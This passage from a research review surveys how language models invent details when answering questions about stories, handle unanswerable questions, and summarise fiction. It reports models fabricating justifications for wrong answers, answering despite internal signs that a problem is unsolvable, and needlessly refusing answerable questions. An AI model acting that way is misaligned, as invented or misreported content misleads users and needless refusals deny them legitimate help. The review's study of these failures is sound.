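The sample is also effectively smaller than it looks, because thirty stories from one template differ only in their nouns, and at temperature zero a model tends to answer them alike. If turbo hallucinated on just one question in one format in every version of the bag story, that would produce 30 hallucinations. The 38 hallucinations could therefore come from one or two repeated errors, and they don't show that turbo would invent details in a tenth of its answers about other stories.

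Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested no people. This matters more for invented details than for the other errors, because readers routinely add things to stories, and some people would surely finish "In the bag, there was" with more than a vest. Without human answers to compare, we can't tell how much of turbo's rate is peculiar to language models. All three models are also long out of date.

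### Longer stories and written reasoning

The bag story has seven sentences, and its hardest question concerns what one character thinks another expects. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) made the task much harder. Its stories average about 26 lines and have five characters, who enter a room together, take turns moving an object between containers, and leave. In half the stories, some characters then give each other false information about where the object is. One question asks where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is. GPT-4 did best of the four models tested, answering slightly under 60% of the questions correctly.

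The researchers read 300 step-by-step answers by hand, half from GPT-4 and half from GPT-3.5, and described five common errors. Most are faults of reasoning, such as confusing the order of events or answering a simpler question than the one in the prompt, but hallucination is the exception. In their example, Benjamin sees a cat, one of many irrelevant facts that the researchers added to the stories as distractions. He never mentions the cat to anyone, yet GPT-4's answer added a further, hypothetical twist in which Ella finds out he had lied about the cat "to distract everyone from his real plan".

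Most of GPT-4's answer draws on the story or the prompt. The cat is in the story, and the prompt told the model to assume that every character tends to lie. GPT-4 added the plan and applied the assumption about lying to a remark that Benjamin never made. The word "suppose" makes this a borderline case, because a guess presented as a guess is not an invented detail. But an answer that then reasons from the supposed plan has the same problem as one that asserts it.

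He and colleagues suggest that models make up such details to reconcile the story with a wrong answer. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because their prompt told the models to answer first and explain afterwards. If a model has already named the wrong container, an accurate account of the story won't support that answer, so the model has to justify it with details from outside the story.

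They also found hallucinations significantly more often in GPT-3.5's answers than in GPT-4's, and concluded that GPT-4 had largely overcome the problem. Ma and colleagues' counts were also higher for turbo than for GPT-4. A model can evidently mostly stop inventing details long before it can track who believes what, since GPT-4 still failed about two fifths of the HI-TOM questions.

### Options and free text

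The answer format affects how often a model answers correctly, as well as whether it reads the prompt as a question or as a story to continue. On the Smarties stories, turbo was right 95% of the time when choosing between two options, against 37% for direct questions. Guessing between the options would have been right about 50% of the time. So turbo could usually pick out the right answer even when it did not give that answer in its own words. It also could not abstain when given the options, because both named an object.

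A model that must choose from a list of options can't answer with a detail of its own invention, but it can choose one that the testers invented. In a sample prompt from HI-TOM, the story mentions three containers and the list offers fifteen, so a model that picks the blue bathtub has placed the carrot in a container that isn't in the story.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, call such a choice an "evidence grounding error". The term covers conclusions that rest on information absent from the context or that name something the context doesn't support. They tested nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and read the reasoning behind wrong answers. In their simplified example, a model settles on a red basket because it "sounds plausible". They list this as one of five recurring errors but don't count how often it occurred.

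DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen model, which both write out long reasoning before they answer, did markedly better on HI-TOM without the answer options. When given the options, both models had often matched these against the story instead of working through it. The options had greatly helped turbo, however.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) also found that whether answer options helped depended on the model. The study used 900 questions about beliefs within beliefs, asking each once for a free-text answer and once with seven options, including "I don't know". The researchers also measured which parts of the prompt influenced the correct choices. In about three quarters of cases, the most influential paragraph was the one that settled the question, but on the most deeply nested questions the models relied more on the options, as people do when they work by elimination. A correct choice is therefore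 weaker evidence that the model got the answer from the story than a correct free-text answer is.

### Newer models

Newer models make almost no mistakes on the original kind of story. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini six Sally-Anne stories, three about what a character believes and three about what one character thinks another believes. They graded the reasoning as well as the answer. The only error was that Grok-3-mini mixed up what two characters knew, and no model invented a detail.

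Familiarity must account for some of this. The models' reasoning sometimes described the story as a classic false-belief test. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) tested models on an exact copy of the Sally-Anne plot and on randomly generated stories of the same length. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 100% on the copy, but on the random stories GPT-4 scored 75% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 87%.

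Getachew and Saparov then generated stories of 100 events, in which characters walk from room to room, and sorted the models' errors. GPT-4's most common error was to reply that there was not enough information, as turbo had done earlier. DeepSeek-R1 most often ran out of space before it finished reasoning. Another frequent error was to name the first room where two characters had met, a wrong answer but one that appears in the story. Twelve students averaged 96% on questions of the same sort, so the stories did contain enough information to answer them.

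Models still invent details when the stories are less familiar. De Haan and colleagues also used longer stories about schoolchildren and their misunderstandings, followed by yes-or-no questions and a request for reasons. They list "inferring things that are not in the story" among the errors. In their example, a character needs to buy something to post a card to his grandmother, and the model answers that he buys the card. They don't say how many errors were of this kind. Claude made no errors when it reasoned before answering.

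With that reasoning turned off, Claude read a story in which Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". When the researchers asked what Jake believed was inside, Claude answered Nike shoes, because the label "would override his memory of what he put inside". Neither the story nor ordinary experience supports this. When they asked why, Claude changed its answer to toys and said the first answer would hold only if Jake's memory were failing. The first explanation fits what He and colleagues described, an unsupported claim that links a story to a wrong answer.

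A model can also answer correctly and then add an invented detail. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on illustrated stories, with questions after each part. To show where models go wrong, it discusses a story from the set of psychological tests it is based on. Marie's mother leaves a small, a medium and a large cookie in the kitchen. Marie tells her father that she wants the big one. He can see only the small and medium cookies from where he stands, so he packs the medium one, believing it is the biggest.

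Most models predicted that the father would pack the large cookie. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick correctly predicted the medium one. When asked why, it answered, "Because Marie's mom said to take the one in the middle." Marie's mother gives no such instruction in the story. A test with only the prediction question would have counted Llama's answer as correct and would not have revealed the invented instruction.

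The other models also came close to inventing a detail. When the researchers told them that the father had packed the medium cookie and asked why, they suggested that the big one might be too large for a snack. The story doesn't give this motive, though the models offered it only as a guess. Only the picture shows what the father can see, so a model that misread the picture couldn't find the reason in the text, and the question "Why?" implied that there was one. The example is therefore weaker evidence about reading than the note in the backpack.

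A purely verbal puzzle in the same tests produced a closer parallel to turbo's answers on the Smarties stories, which included both invented details and abstentions. In the puzzle, a child is looking for something that is in one of two places. She looks in one and doesn't find it, so it must be in the other. Chen and colleagues report that models sometimes named a third place and sometimes replied that the location was unknown.

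The models' overall scores put a rough limit on how often invented details led to wrong answers. On the 399 stories whose text contains everything needed, presented without pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 answered every question correctly in 93% of stories, GPT-5.4 in 87% and Llama 4 Maverick in 56%. Claude therefore made errors in 27 stories, and most of those errors may have had other causes. The limit doesn't cover harmless-looking additions, because another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers by comparing their meaning with the expected answer and could have marked "a vest and a key" correct.

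Chen and colleagues also gave the test to eight volunteers, a small human comparison that Ma and colleagues lacked. Those who saw no pictures got 76% of the text-only stories entirely right, a lower share than the best models. Some overlooked details, and some seemed to overthink the questions rather than rely only on the stories. One of them abstained even though the story plainly stated which toy the mother bought. The researchers did not count how often people or models added details that were not in the stories.

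Few other studies have counted invented details. Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser (2025), in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models*, cite six theory-of-mind studies in which hallucination was a problem, but compare no rates. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) comes closest to a proper count. In that study, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, a small Gemma model and a person inferred what the speakers in six dialogues believed. Beliefs with no support were counted separately from beliefs that contradicted the record, a distinction missing from Ma and colleagues' table. But the study used dialogues rather than stories, and its models are from 2025 or earlier. There is still no rate from a current model to compare with turbo's 7.2% and GPT-4's 1.5% on short false-belief stories.

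## Questions that the story does not answer

Nearly every question in a false-belief test can be answered from the story, so a model that replies that the answer isn't given has usually made a mistake. Outside such tests, people often ask about things that a text doesn't cover, because they can't know what it covers until they have read it. For example, someone may ask how much notice a lease requires when the lease never mentions notice.

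A question about a passage is answerable if the passage, together with ordinary knowledge, supports a particular answer. "What would Juanita expect to find in the bag?" is answerable because people usually believe labels, although some of the models Ma and colleagues tested declined to answer questions like it. "What color was the vest?" is unanswerable. The vest must have had a color, but the story doesn't mention it, so the right response is to abstain, for example by replying "The story doesn't say."

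"What did the note say?" is unanswerable because the story has no note. The question contains a false presupposition, meaning it assumes something that isn't in the story. A model that replies "The story doesn't say what the note said" abstains but still implies that there was a note. A better reply is that the story mentions no note.

Some questions have two answers that fit the story. Neila puts the bag back, but it is unclear whether she then leaves, so the answer to "Was Neila still in the attic when Juanita came in?" could be yes or no. A good reply mentions both possibilities. A model that answers "No, she had left" has invented an event, but this is harder to notice than an invented note because every person and place in the event comes from the story.

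### What a question takes for granted

*LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) describes presuppositions as background that speakers treat as already shared. Particular words introduce them. For example, "the note" presupposes that there is a note, and "Neila stopped reading" presupposes that she had been reading. A presupposition remains when a statement is negated or turned into a question. "Neila read the note", "Neila didn't read the note" and "Did Neila read the note?" all presuppose a note, so anyone who answers the question with a plain yes or no accepts that there is one.

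Hearers usually add a speaker's presuppositions to what they believe, which linguists call accommodation. If a woman says that she has to take her dog to the vet, a hearer who didn't know about the dog learns that she has one. Sieker and colleagues point out that the hearer is less likely to accept the presupposition if the animal is a penguin. Accommodation is normally cooperative, because it saves speakers from stating every fact in advance and challenging an assumption interrupts the conversation. It is also sensible when the speaker knows more than the hearer, as people do about their own pets.

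The person asking about a story and the one answering can both consult the text. Someone who read the bag story last week might reasonably assume they had forgotten the note, but a model has the whole story in its prompt. If it answers as though the note were in the story, it invents a detail based on the questioner's mistake.

Most presuppositions are harmless, since even "What was in the bag?" presupposes a bag. In *What Makes a Good Query?*, Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026) used 369,837 questions and GPT-4o to study which features of questions are associated with wrong answers. The odds that a question fell into a riskier category were only 6% higher if it contained a presupposition, and two thirds lower if it was answerable. These are correlations, and a language model assigned the labels. The answerable questions also differed too much from the others for the researchers to isolate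 the effect of answerability.

### From SQuAD 2.0 to AbstentionBench

*Know What You Don't Know* (2018), by Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added unanswerable questions to an existing collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. For each paragraph, crowdworkers wrote up to five questions that it could not answer. The questions had to refer to things in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For the bag story, "What did Juanita put in the bag?" would qualify. Juanita puts nothing in the bag, but a system that looks for an object near the word "bag" will answer "a vest".

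*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that SQuAD 2.0 has 53,775 unanswerable questions. Earlier collections had included some, mostly by accident, and these were easy to detect because the text offered no plausible answer. The ones in SQuAD 2.0 were much harder. A strong system's score for overlap with the expected answers was 86% on the original SQuAD and 66% on SQuAD 2.0. By 2019, a system that had also trained on machine-written unanswerable questions had reached 83% on SQuAD 2.0.

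Systems of that period answered by selecting words from the paragraph, so they could choose the wrong detail but could not invent a note. A model that writes freely can do either, so the same kind of question also tests whether it invents details.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and tested 20 models. They count as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that expresses doubt or points out a problem with the question. Many of the datasets need no passage, such as questions about the future or about matters of taste. Those closest to reading a story include:

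- SQuAD 2.0
- QASPER, which asks about complete computer science papers
- MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts
- BBQ, which asks questions that invite a stereotype, with or without the information that would settle them
- WorldSense, which describes how objects are arranged and sometimes leaves the relation between two of them open

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified whether each response was an abstention, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. Its instructions counted either a correction or a plain refusal as an abstention when a question had a false premise. The response "I can't tell you what the note said" could therefore count, even though it still implies that there was a note.

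The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Some of the models had reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long reasoning before it answers. For two of these, the researchers also tested the ordinary model it was built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built from Llama 3.3, and s1.1 from Qwen2.5.

| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention on unanswerable questions |
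|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | yes | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | no | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B | yes | 80% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | no | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | yes | 80% | 66% |

In the two matched pairs, reasoning training raised accuracy slightly and cut abstention by 20 and 28 percentage points. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average, 24. But OpenAI's o1 abstained almost as often as GPT-4o, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily reduce abstention that much. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions with 8 billion weights and 68% with 405 billion.

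These averages mix reading with general knowledge. In a separate comparison more relevant to stories, the researchers followed one family of models, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training after pretraining. Abstention tended to improve in most categories but got worse for questions whose context lacks a key detail, the category that contains all five datasets listed above. All these models are now old, so the figures are better evidence about the effects of training than about what current models do.

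### Recognizing a gap and answering anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed doubt more often in the reasoning they wrote before answering than in their final answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied this mismatch by giving five small reasoning models a set of unsolvable mathematics problems, many of which lacked a necessary fact. The prompt told the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. They did so on only 17–54% of the problems. In one failure, a model invented a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate the answer. In others, the model kept reasoning until it reached its length limit.

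The researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points, such as the word "wait", and made the model answer immediately. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of space, it abstained correctly at one of these points. The researchers also asked the model to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often gave a correct reason. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the request presupposes that the problem is unanswerable, and a model that accepts this will look for a flaw whether or not it had already noticed one.

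Liu and colleagues therefore also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They used 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems as training data. By the end of the reasoning, the probes for most models classified more than 80% of new problems correctly. So the activations contained information about solvability that often didn't affect the answer.

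"Err knowingly" is a strong description of this result. A probe could be detecting signs of difficulty, such as repeated failed attempts, rather than recognition that a fact is missing. It is also unclear whether the finding extends to stories, because a missing number blocks a calculation, while a model can say the vest is blue without meeting any such obstacle.

### Tests with and without a passage

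Many recent tests of false presuppositions supply no passage, so they measure a model's factual knowledge as well as its tendency to challenge a question. Sieker and colleagues wrote 1,104 questions in German that placed politicians at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke at the Christian Democrats' conference. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%. A model that hasn't learned who Klingbeil is has little basis for rejecting the question, so the smaller models' failures may partly reflect gaps in knowledge.

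Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into queries that assumed the claim with increasing force. With reasoning switched on, models including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims, and 37–70% when the queries were most forceful. But those queries were demands for an article supporting the claim, so some of the models may have been doing a writing task rather than accepting a premise.

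Reasoning improved overall accuracy in this test by 2 to 11 points, but it was associated with less abstention in the matched pairs from AbstentionBench. This may be because the tasks differ. A model can reject a false claim about medicine by recalling a fact that contradicts it, and longer reasoning gives it more opportunities to do so. No remembered fact contradicts the claim that there is a note in Neila's bag, so the model has to detect that the story doesn't mention one.

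*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice when a question cannot be properly answered from a passage. It starts with 100 questions about Wikipedia passages that all the leading models in the study could answer. Language models then altered the question or the passage to create 1,600 test cases. Some alterations removed a necessary fact, some made the question assume something false, such as that a company has a "Mars division", and some made two answers possible. A human expert approved 93% of a sample of these cases.

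The models had to answer or give the correct reason for refusing. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, giving the correct reason in 73% of the cases that called for a refusal. On a second set, with several documents per question, it scored only 36%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47%. A refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure, so these figures understate how often the models declined to answer. Models often gave missing information as the reason when the real problem was something else, such as ambiguity.

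### People and things missing from long documents

The largest test with supplied documents uses a method called RIKER, described in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026). A program fills a database with invented facts, such as who leases which property to whom, and then uses templates to turn them into documents. Because the database lists everything in the documents, anything missing from it is also missing from them. As with newly written stories, a model can't have learned the documents' contents in training.

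*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models at up to three document lengths and four temperatures. Some of the questions ask about a person or thing that appears in none of the documents, like the question about the note, or about a detail that a particular document omits, like the color of the vest. A model fabricates if it gives a specific answer to one of these instead of reporting that the information isn't there. The table gives the fabrication rates for six of the models, each at its best temperature.

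| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8% | 22.1% | 33.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% | 56.7% | not tested |

At the shortest length, the median model fabricated answers to about a quarter of the trap questions. Most models got worse as the documents got longer, some dramatically. Roig also reports that no model kept its fabrication rate below 10% at the longest length, but only 11 models were tested there, and they did not include five of the seven best at the shortest length. Even the shortest length, 32,000 tokens, is thousands of times longer than a sentence about a bag, so these rates can't be applied to very short stories. The tests also excluded closed models such as GPT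 and Claude, and they date from the end of 2025.

A model can be good at finding facts in a text and still often invent details that the text does not give. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both answered about 90–91% of questions correctly when the fact was in a single document, but on the trap questions GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B about half the time. A single accuracy score would obscure this difference by combining the two abilities.

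Temperature mattered much less than the choice of model. Across 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, fabrication was lowest at temperature zero in 47% of cases and at one of three higher settings in 53%. If temperature had no effect, zero would be lowest only about a quarter of the time, so on fabrication alone the figures slightly favor zero. Roig, however, treats them as evidence against the common advice to set the temperature to zero.

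### The trade-off between refusing and inventing

A model that refuses every question never invents an answer, so a low rate of invented answers means little without the rate of needless refusals. In RefusalBench, models that answered fewer of the questions they should have refused tended to refuse more of the answerable ones (correlation −0.78). GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Those answerable questions contained slight flaws meant to trigger refusals, so GPT-4o would probably refuse ordinary questions less often.

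The prompt also matters. RefusalBench told models that they could refuse and gave them codes for doing so. In the main AbstentionBench tests, which did not encourage abstention, GPT-4o abstained on only 69% of unanswerable questions, and models in general rarely abstained when they should have answered. Much of a model's apparent tendency to answer or abstain may come from its instructions.

Suppose people ask 100 questions about stories, 20 of them unanswerable. The three models below are made up, and for simplicity they are always right when they answer an answerable question.

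| Model | Correct answers | Needless refusals | Correct abstentions | Invented answers | Correct responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 80 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 84 |
| Cautious | 56 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 74 |
| Selective | 76 | 4 | 18 | 2 | 94 |

The bold model gives more correct responses than the cautious one, but 16 of its 96 answers are invented, compared with 2 of the cautious model's 58. Which model is better depends on how much harm an invented answer does compared with a needless refusal. If it does c times as much, the bold model's total harm is 16c and the cautious model's is 24 + 2c, so the two are equal when c is about 1.7. For an invented clause in a lease, c is probably higher than that, but for an invented color for a vest it may not be.

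The scores also depend on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If 50 of the 100 questions were unanswerable and each model kept the same rates, the bold model would give 60 correct responses and the cautious model 80. A test like SQuAD 2.0, whose evaluation questions are about half unanswerable, can therefore give a higher score to a model that would be less useful to people who mostly ask answerable questions.

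Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found this problem in research on false presuppositions. They compared asking a model directly with methods for catching false presuppositions. Many of these methods check a question's assumptions before answering it. The methods that caught more false presuppositions tended to do worse on ordinary questions, because weak checking also rejected true presuppositions. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash working from memory rejected 93% of the false presuppositions but accepted only 33% of the true ones, compared with 100% and 0% for a checker that rejected everything.

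To estimate the effect in ordinary use, the researchers read 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13% of them. When they weighted the scores by that rate, asking the model directly did best. At that rate, a method has to gain almost seven points on questions with false presuppositions to make up for each point it loses on the rest. The sample is small, and the share may be higher in fields such as medicine, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their questions also concern the real world, where a checker may fail to find evidence for something true. Checking whether a seven-sentence story mentions a note should be much easier, so a method that checks may lose fewer points on questions without false presuppositions when they are about short stories.

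Better recognition of unanswerable questions can also weaken the trade-off, as it does for the selective model in the example. Liu and colleagues used their probes to detect when a problem was probably unsolvable and then encouraged the model to abstain. For the smallest Llama-based model they tested, abstention on unsolvable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on solvable ones fell only from 62% to 61%.

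## Invented details in summaries of long stories

When a model answers a question about a story, it makes one statement, which a doubtful reader can check against the text. When it summarizes a novel, it chooses what to report and makes many statements, drawn from a text that can be more than a thousand times longer than the story about Neila's bag. The person who asked for the summary has often not read the novel and may never do so.

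A summary with more statements is more likely to contain an error, even if the error rate per statement stays the same. In VeriGray, a collection of labeled summaries that Ding and colleagues built, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful. If each sentence in a ten-sentence summary has a 6% chance of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are supported is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. The summary therefore has about a 46% chance of containing at least one error.

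Errors in a summary are probably not independent, because a model that mistakes who is telling the story will get several sentences wrong for the same reason. Some studies count faulty summaries and others count faulty sentences or claims, and converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the errors cluster. If 6% of the sentences in a set of ten-sentence summaries are wrong, 60% of the summaries are faulty when none has more than one wrong sentence, but only 6% are faulty when all ten sentences in each faulty summary are wrong.

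### Why fiction is harder to report than news

News articles usually state what happened, but fiction often leaves the reader to work it out from dialogue and behavior, tells events out of order, or misleads the reader on purpose. *Reading Subtext* (Subbiah, Zhang, et al., 2024) gives the example of a narrator at a summit who says, "The cold settled into me." The writer meant that the narrator died there, but the story never mentions the death, so any summary of the scene has to include an inference. A model inferred wrongly, writing in its summary that the narrator had decided to stay at the summit.

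Unreliable narrators cause a different problem. In another story, a man who says he wants a "small, normal life" meets a woman and thinks she is just like him. GPT-4's summary described both as wanting a simple life. This follows from what the man says, but readers are not supposed to believe him, and nothing else in the story suggests that she wants this. All three models in the study got lower average ratings on the ten stories with unreliable narrators than on the other fifteen. The ratings covered the summaries' general quality as well as their faithfulness, and ten stories is a small sample.

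Refuting a claim can also require reading a whole book. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang et al., 2024) quotes a summary in which Patricia Liu discovers that June has sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts her about it. The reader who checked this claim rejected it because Patricia never confronts June, which no single sentence in the novel shows. The note in Neila's bag is also absent from its source, but a reader can confirm that by reading seven sentences.

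Similar errors have reached the public. In December 2025, Amazon withdrew an AI-made video recap of the first season of *Fallout*, a television series about the aftermath of a nuclear war, because viewers noticed mistakes in it. The recap set the scenes before the war in the 1950s. TheWrap's *Amazon Puts Error-Riddled AI ‘Fallout’ Recap Back in the Vault* explains that they take place in 2077, in a world designed to look like the 1950s. The recap's date therefore contradicts the series, but the mistake is understandable. Viewers who see 1950s cars and kitchens will assume the 1950s unless they are told otherwise, as the principle of minimal departure predicts.

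The recap also said that a character called the Ghoul gives the heroine, Lucy, a choice to "die or leave with him". In the series, he lets her choose between staying behind and joining him to look for her father. Gizmodo (2025) called the ultimatum a hallucination. A viewer quoted in The Independent's *Amazon removes AI recap from Fallout after mistakes* objected that the line sounded as if the Ghoul would kill her himself. The threat is best described as an invented detail added to a real scene.

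### Two studies from 2024

Researchers testing summaries of fiction need stories that weren't in the models' training data and readers who know those stories well. To get both, Subbiah and colleagues recruited nine experienced writers, who supplied 25 stories that they had never put online. The longest had just under 10,000 tokens. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B summarized each story, and the story's author judged the summaries.

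For one question, the writers judged whether each summary misrepresented details or made things up. They gave the top score, meaning everything was correct, to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude's and 8% of Llama's. Claude refused to summarize two stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery, and the researchers left these out of its figures.

Some of the remaining summaries were mostly accurate but unclear about some details, which earned them the second-highest score. Most of the writers also marked individual errors, and they marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in the summaries they had given the top score, for being fully correct. Even the person who wrote the story can miss an error on a first reading, or notice it and not count it.

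The writers marked 104 faithfulness errors, 62 of them in Llama's summaries. The most common kinds concerned what characters did (39) and what they felt (23). Llama's input limit was too small for the longer stories, so the researchers had it summarize sections separately and then summarize the summaries. This probably explains many of its 15 errors about who a character was, since a model that processes one section at a time can merge two characters or split one into two. In a category separate from faithfulness, the writers marked another 104 passages as interpretations that the story didn't support. Some of these may also be inventions, such as a motive that a summary gives a character as part of its analysis.

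Kim and colleagues had five models summarize 26 complete novels, which were published in 2023 or 2024 and averaged 121,000 tokens. To choose the novels, they recruited 14 people and bought the books these readers said they had already read for pleasure. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, which the readers checked against the novels. Checking the five summaries of one novel took about 11 hours and cost $200.

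| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

Claude's lead looks smaller when whole summaries are compared instead of individual claims. Its summaries contained about 23 claims each, so if errors were independent, nearly 40% of the summaries would include at least one unfaithful claim, and almost 90% would include at least one that was not fully supported.

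Claude could take in up to 180,000 tokens at once, enough to fit most of the books whole. GPT-4 Turbo and the other models processed the books in chunks and then merged the results. GPT-4 Turbo's chunks were up to 100,000 tokens long, and the others' were about 2,000. GPT-4 had nearly the same share of faithful claims as GPT-4 Turbo with chunks a fiftieth of the size, so Claude's lead is probably not due only to reading more at once.

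The researchers then analyzed 205 of the unfaithful claims. The largest group, 38.6%, concerned the state of a character or relationship, such as whether a man was under pressure from his father. Another 31.5% concerned events, 11.2% causes and effects, 11.2% the book as a whole, and 7.5% characters' thoughts.

The study also recorded what it took to refute each claim. Readers could refute 36.8% of the claims directly, such as one about a "brief affair" between two people who are married in the book. Another 50.2% required indirect reasoning. One such claim was that a character named Dean stirs up tensions with a palace server, and the reader replied that the tension "can't be inferred from the book". The remaining claims depended on a subjective judgment or on information from outside the book. The affair contradicts the book and the tension is an invented detail, but the study labeled both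 "unfaithful", so it gives no separate rate for invented details.

### How a summary is checked

Checking a set of summaries by hand can take 11 hours, so most newer studies use a program instead. The program usually breaks the summary into claims, finds the part of the source relevant to each claim, and checks whether the source supports it.

Suppose a summary of the bag story includes the sentence "Neila opened a bag in the attic and found a vest and a note." It contains at least three claims, that Neila opened a bag in the attic, that it held a vest, and that it held a note. If one is false, a checker that grades whole sentences records one failure out of one, while a checker that grades claims records one out of three. Each claim also has to make sense alone, so Kim and colleagues told GPT-4 to replace pronouns with names and to include times, places and causes where possible. They read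 100 of the resulting claims and found no information that wasn't in the summaries.

The next step, finding the relevant part of the source, works better for contradictions than for inventions. A common method is keyword search, which ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. For the claim that the bag contained a plate, a search finds the sentence saying there was no plate. For the claim that it contained a note, a search can at best return the sentence about the vest, and the checker must then decide whether a note might appear elsewhere. The checker can read all of a seven-sentence story, but in a novel, failing to find support in five passages doesn't show that there is none.

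Many systems use a trained entailment classifier to decide whether a passage supports a claim. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that takes the source as a premise and the claim as a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. A probability above 0.5 counts as support. Contradictions and invented details are both labeled "not entailed", so a rate based on such a classifier combines them.

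The alternative is to give a general language model the source and the claim and ask whether the claim is faithful. Kim and colleagues tried this on 723 claims from seven of the novels. The best setup gave Claude 3 Opus the whole book with every claim, and it scored an F1 of 58.2 out of 100 on finding the unfaithful ones. F1 combines the share of flagged claims that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful claims that the model flags. Giving the model only the quotations that human readers had chosen as evidence worked worse than giving it the whole book, which suggests that even well-chosen extracts leave out context the model needs.

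When Subbiah and colleagues applied this method to their short stories, it rated the summaries of all three models as about 99% faithful on average. The writers had found large differences between the models, but a reader who saw only the automatic scores would have concluded that Llama was as reliable as GPT-4.

Judges have improved since, but their error rates can still exceed the rates they measure. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a person who labeled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the models' verdicts. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, gave labels that differed from the person's on 10–14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, on up to 29%. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of supported sentences and 10% of unsupported ones, and the true rate of unsupported sentences is 6%. It will flag 14.8% of sentences, more than double the true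 rate, and nearly two thirds of the flagged sentences will be supported. Such a judge may still rank models correctly if it makes the same mistakes about all of them.

People disagree as well, and simple percentages can hide how much. If two annotators each label 90% of claims "faithful" at random, they will agree on 82% of them by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

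Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If the two annotators agree on 91% of claims, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Three researchers who sorted 60 of the errors from *Reading Subtext* by type reached 0.51 on a version of kappa for more than two people. They knew that every item was an error but often disagreed about its type, such as whether it concerned an action or a feeling.

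### LongNovel and the effect of length on detection

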